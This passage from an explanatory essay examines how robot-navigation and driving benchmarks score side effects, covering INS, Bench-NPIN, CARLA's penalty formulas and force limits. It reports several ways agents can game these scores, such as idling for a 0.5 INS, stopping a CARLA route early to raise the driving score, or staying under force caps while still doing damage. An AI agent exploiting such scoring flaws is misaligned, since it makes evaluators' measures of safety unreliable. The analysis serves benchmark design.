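$S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $l_0$ is the length of the robot's path, and $L^*$ is the length of the shortest path with all movable objects removed. If objects block that path and the robot can't shift them, even a perfect robot scores below 1.

Effort efficiency is the average of a mass fraction, for what the robot displaced, and a force fraction, for how hard it pushed:

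$$E_{\text{eff}} = \frac{E_{\text{mass}} + E_{\text{force}}}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{mass}} = \frac{m_0 l_0}{m_0 l_0 + m_1 l_1 + \dots + m_K l_K}, \qquad E_{\text{force}} = \frac{TG}{TG + F_0 + F_1 + \dots + F_T}$$

The robot is object 0, with mass $m_0$, and the $K$ movable objects have masses $m_i$ and travel distances $l_i$. $G$ is the robot's weight in newtons, $T$ is the duration of the run, and $F_t$ is the force the robot applies at time $t$ to its surroundings, excluding the floor. If the robot moves nothing and presses on nothing, both fractions are 1.

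INS is a weighted average of the two parts:

$$INS_\alpha = \alpha P_{\text{eff}} + (1-\alpha) E_{\text{eff}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where only effort counts, to 1, where only the path counts. Xia and colleagues compared robots at several values without prescribing one. Yokoyama and colleagues, who won the interactive navigation track of the 2021 iGibson Challenge, weighted path and effort equally ($\alpha = 0.5$).

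### Pushing a box or going round it

Suppose a 20 kg robot drives at 0.5 m/s, and a 2 kg box blocks its shortest path, which is 10 m long. The robot can push the box 1 m, which takes about 10 newtons for 2 seconds, or go around it, which makes the route 11 m long.

If the robot pushes, its path efficiency is 1. The mass fraction is (20 × 10) / (20 × 10 + 2 × 1), or 0.990. The run lasts 200 steps of a tenth of a second and the robot weighs 196 newtons, so $TG$ is 39,200. The push adds 10 newtons in each of 20 steps, or 200 in total, and the force fraction is 39,200 / 39,400, or 0.995. The table also shows a 20 kg table, which takes about 98 newtons to push:

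| What the robot does | Path efficiency | Effort efficiency | INS, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the 2 kg box 1 m | 1 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Pushes a 20 kg table 1 m | 1 | 0.931 | 0.965 |
| Takes the 11 m route and touches nothing | 0.909 | 1 | 0.955 |

Pushing the light box scores higher than going round it, which seems reasonable, but pushing a table as heavy as the robot also scores higher than a 1 m detour. When the score's terms are weighted equally, going round the box scores higher than pushing it only if the detour is shorter than about 8 cm.

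The result depends on $\alpha$, so whoever picks it decides which objects a robot should push. The detour scores higher than the table push when effort has more than 57% of the weight, but higher than the box push only when effort has more than 92%.

The penalty also depends on the robot's own mass. If a 100 kg robot pushes the same box the same distance, the mass fraction rises from 0.990 to 0.998. Heavy robots can therefore disturb more for the same loss of score, which is hard to justify if the score is meant to protect the room.

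### What a robot gets for doing nothing

The success term $S$ multiplies path efficiency but not effort efficiency. A robot that rolls forward 1 cm and stops has a path efficiency of 0 and an effort efficiency of 1, so its INS is 0.5 with equal weights. (If a robot never moves, the mass fraction is 0/0, so the software needs a special rule for that case.) A robot that reaches its goal scores less than 0.5 if its two efficiencies add up to less than 1, for instance a path efficiency of 0.33 from a very long route and an effort efficiency of 0.6.

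Aimless driving can even raise the mass fraction of a failed run. Suppose a robot has pushed the 20 kg table 1 m and can no longer reach the goal. If it stops after 10 m of driving, its mass fraction is 0.909. If it drives in circles until it has covered 40 m, the fraction is 0.976, because the same disturbance is a smaller share of all the movement.

These effects matter in practice. One agent that Yokoyama and colleagues tested reached the goal in 61.2% of episodes and scored 15.5 out of 100 on SPL, 92.8 on effort efficiency and 54.2 on INS. All seven versions of their agent scored between 52.7 and 54.9 on INS, less than five points above the 50 that a robot would get for rolling forward 1 cm. Training with simulated pedestrians raised the success rate by about 11 points but INS by only 2.

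Yokoyama and colleagues used success rate as their primary metric and compared the challenge entries by it, with theirs at 31% and the runner-up at 27%. INS values fell in a narrow range, which is a good reason to prefer success rate. Their training reward had no term specific to pushing objects, so a team could win the interactive track without training its robot to keep disturbance low.

### Does a penalty teach a robot what to push?

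Xia and colleagues tested whether developers can control the trade-off in training. They gave robots 10 points for reaching the goal and deducted 0, 0.1 or 1 point for each step in which the robot touched a movable object. The penalty was the same whether the object was a cup or a sofa.

With no penalty, a small TurtleBot still steered around sofas, which it couldn't move. With the 0.1 penalty it also avoided baskets, and with the 1-point penalty it avoided cups too. The larger Fetch robot could push small tables and sofas, and it learned to touch more objects.

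For Fetch, the 0.1 penalty raised effort efficiency and left path efficiency almost unchanged, so some of the earlier contact must have been unnecessary. The 1-point penalty raised effort efficiency further but greatly lowered path efficiency. Some robots took long detours, and others got blocked and never reached the goal. A moderate penalty seems the better choice here. However, the tests used only two unfamiliar buildings, and the robots were given waypoints along the shortest path as part of their input.

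### Keeping the two numbers apart

*Bench-NPIN* covers robots that push things without grasping them. For navigation, it reports an efficiency score like the one in INS and a separate effort score:

$$I_{\text{nav}} = \frac{m_0 l_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} m_i l_i}$$

This is the mass fraction from INS without the force fraction. Zhong and colleagues derive it from the work done against friction, which is proportional to an object's mass times the distance it is pushed. The friction coefficient cancels if it is the same everywhere.

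Zhong and colleagues illustrate the scores with a U-shaped maze containing five movable obstacles, through which a person steered the robot along three paths. The shortest path scored 0.86 for efficiency and 0.56 for effort. That effort score means the obstacles' mass times the distance they moved came to 79% of the robot's mass times the distance it travelled. On the longest path, the robot touched nothing and scored 0.54 for efficiency and 1.00 for effort. The researchers suggest that a path in between may offer the best trade-off.

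If we combined the two scores as INS does and weighted them equally, the long path would score 0.77 and the short path 0.71. The short path would score higher if efficiency had more than 58% of the weight. Reporting both scores separately lets readers choose weights that suit their setting, such as a warehouse or a museum.

Reporting effort and efficiency separately makes the problem of the idle robot easier to see, though it doesn't solve it. Zhong and colleagues trained two agents in the maze with different learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and ran each for 200 episodes. Their average effort scores were almost the same, 0.85 and 0.84. But SAC seldom reached the goal, and its median efficiency was close to zero. SAC's effort score was good partly because the agent rarely got far enough to push anything.

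Moving objects can also be the whole task, as when a robot has to push boxes into a receptacle. Here the formula for navigation would penalise the robot for doing its job. *Bench-NPIN* therefore adds the necessary work to the numerator:

$$I_{\text{manip}} = \frac{m_0 l_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} S_i\, m_i l_i^*}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} m_i l_i}$$

$S_i$ is 1 if the robot delivered box $i$, and $l_i^*$ is the shortest distance from that box to its destination. Suppose a 10 kg robot drives 10 m. It delivers one 5 kg box by pushing it 3 m, although 2 m was enough, and knocks another 5 kg box 1 m without delivering it. The score is (100 + 10) / (100 + 15 + 5), or 0.92. The robot loses points only for pushing the first box an extra metre and accidentally knocking the second.

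Weighing disturbance by its size is a sensible way to handle contact that the task requires, but it still favours doing little. In a test where robots had to clear ten boxes from an area, SAC had the best effort score and took long paths with little pushing. But a specialised method called SAM was the most efficient and cleared every box in every episode.

### Multiplying by a penalty

The public leaderboard for CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, calculates a driving score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. A car that doesn't move scores zero, so this design avoids the main flaw in INS.

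CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the factor by a fixed number for each infraction. The organisers chose 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle and 0.65 for a static object, such as a lamp post. A car that finished the route but hit one pedestrian and one lamp post would score 100 × 0.50 × 0.65, or 32.5.

The penalties rank collisions by what the car hit, which mass and force can't do. But they also create uncomfortable trade-offs, since a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40.

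Repeated multiplication had another effect on long routes. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that a car could raise its score by giving up early. If infractions multiply the penalty by $I$ per kilometre on average, and the car completes a fraction $x$ of a route $L$ kilometres long, its expected score is roughly

$$DS(x) \approx 100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

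The first $x$ grows in proportion to distance, but the penalty factor shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks at $x = -1/(L \ln I)$. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated $I$ at 0.43 for their own system on routes averaging about 10.3 km, which puts the peak at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested how stopping early affects a car's driving score. When the car attempted the whole route, it completed 68.5% on average and scored 0.96 out of 100. When they made it stop early, it completed 11.5% and scored 5.10, a fivefold increase, although it drove no better. They noted that no good entry on the official test had completed more than 18.1% of the route, and inferred that all of them stopped early in some way, deliberately or not.

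In March 2025, CARLA changed the penalty for this reason. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new formula:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a static object. For a car that finishes the route, the two versions compare as follows:

| Collisions | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
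|---|---|---|
| 1 pedestrian | 50 | 50 |
| 1 static object | 65 | 62.5 |
| 5 static objects | 11.6 | 25 |
| 10 static objects | 1.3 | 14.3 |

The new penalty is a reciprocal, although CARLA called it linear. It removes the incentive that Zimmerlin and colleagues found, because at a steady rate of infractions the score now always rises with distance. But later collisions now reduce the score by a smaller fraction. The sixth collision with a static object used to remove 35% of the remaining score, and now removes 13%. Hitting one pedestrian still halves the score, so the trade between hitting a pedestrian and missing the last 60% of the route is unchanged.

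Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies route completion by $I$ itself, the penalty per kilometre, so that the penalty no longer compounds with distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this version on CARLA's long validation routes, where cars usually commit several infractions. It uses the official score elsewhere.

A graded score can also make a system look closer to ready than a gated score does. On a set of 220 short routes, the system built by Zimmerlin and colleagues had an average driving score of 84.2 but earned the full 100 on only 67.3% of routes. *PlanT 2.0* points out that this stricter success rate doesn't depend on how severe a failure was. The driving score does reflect severity, but its average doesn't show how many routes earned the full 100.

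### Limits on contact force

Another design allows contact up to a limit and fails the robot if it exceeds that limit. *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) uses this design for a robot that picks objects from cluttered furniture. An episode fails if the contact force on the arm and body adds up to more than 5,000 newtons. The limit is meant to prevent damage to the robot and its surroundings.

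If the simulator adds the force to a running total once per step, a robot can press with 25 newtons for all 200 steps of an episode, or strike once with 4,900 newtons, and get the same success score as a robot that touched nothing.

The force limit does allow gentle contact. Szot and colleagues trained some robots without cameras, expecting them to crash into the clutter. The robots succeeded in 78% of episodes in unfamiliar layouts by moving the arm slowly and feeling their way. They exceeded the force limit twice as often as robots with cameras, but a ban on all contact would probably have failed many of their successful runs as well.

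In training, a separate term in the reward penalised force at each step. The printed formula deducts the larger of 1 and a thousandth of the force in newtons, so the robot would lose at least one point per step even if it touched nothing. The formula was probably meant to deduct the smaller of the two. The robot would then lose 0.1 points for a 100-newton contact and 1 point for anything above 1,000 newtons, compared with a reward of 20 points for success.

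Szot and colleagues set the 5,000-newton limit by hand, and other developers have chosen different limits. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) added a total limit of 10,000 newtons for opening and closing drawers and fridges, where the original benchmark had none. It attributes its robots' poor results on those tasks mainly to this limit, so success rates from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same task.

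Developers can also base the limit on people's behaviour. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which studies when a robot-control model should decline to act, replayed 50 expert demonstrations of each task in simulation and recorded the peak force in each. It set the limit at the 99th percentile of those peaks plus 10 newtons, with a minimum of 50 newtons. This suits the limit to the task, but with 50 demonstrations the 99th percentile is close to the maximum, so the roughest demonstration largely sets the limit. If the experts used too much force, robots that did the same would appear safe.

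Some tasks also need a minimum force. If a score for wiping rewarded only low force, it would favour a robot that held the cloth above the table. *Contact Harness* (2026) tests robots on jobs such as wiping a surface and writing with a pen. Its main comparison reports force alongside success but sets no force limit. In a further experiment, any force that the robot sustains for at least 0.2 seconds must stay at or below 50 newtons. For wiping, the robot must also press with at least 5 newtons while it removes 80 of the 100 marks.

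### Compared with what?

A displacement score needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. INS and *Bench-NPIN* add up the total distance each object travels. Ni and colleagues, who trained robot arms to leave kitchens undisturbed, compared only the objects' starting and ending positions, which measures disarrangement, or how far the room is from its original state.

Suppose three robots each have to get past a chair:

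| What happens to the chair | Displacement at the end | Distance travelled in total |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes it 1 m aside and leaves it there | 1 m | 1 m |
| The robot pushes it 1 m aside, then puts it back | 0 | 2 m |
| The robot drags it 5 m round the room and back to its place | 0 | 5 m |

If a score adds up the total distance that objects move, a robot that puts a chair back counts as twice as disruptive as one that leaves it in the way. Doors are among the movable objects in the benchmark by Xia and colleagues, so a robot that closes a door behind it would lose effort efficiency compared with one that leaves it open. A score that compares only where objects start and end rewards the robot for putting the chair back, but doesn't penalize it for dragging the chair round the room first. Neither measure would record whether the chair scratched the floor or hit a pet on the way.

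People in a household probably care more about where a chair ends up than how far it moved in total, but the total movement matters more for a full glass. A benchmark can easily record both because the simulator already tracks each object's position at every step.

Both baselines also assume that only the robot moves things. If a person pulls out a chair during the run, a comparison with the starting position wrongly attributes the movement to the robot. The benchmark would need to record who moved the chair, or run the same scene without the robot and compare the results.

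### A vase is light

Mass and force are easy to get from the simulator, but they are poor measures of value. Suppose the 20 kg robot on its 10 m route knocks over a 1 kg vase with a 10-newton tap lasting one step, and the vase's centre moves 30 cm as it falls. The effort efficiency is 0.999 and the INS with equal weights is 0.9996. Knocking over the vase lowers the robot's score less than an eighth as much as pushing the cardboard box does. The vase would have to count as 67 kg to lower the mass fraction as much as the 20 kg table did.

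Force limits have the same problem. The tap's force is 0.2% of the 5,000 newtons that *Habitat 2.0* allows. A robot could knock over every glass on a table without exceeding the limit, and still succeed if it then picked up the right object.

A benchmark can weight each kind of object differently, as CARLA does for pedestrians, vehicles and static objects. It could also weight damage by repair price, which would at least make explicit how much one kind of damage counts relative to another. But someone has to label every object, and under a price list, a chipped family heirloom would still count only as an old mug.

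For most household tasks, a mixed rule would prevent an agent from making up for serious harm with a short route. Pushing chairs and boxes could lower the score gradually, while breaking something fragile or hitting a person would set it to zero.
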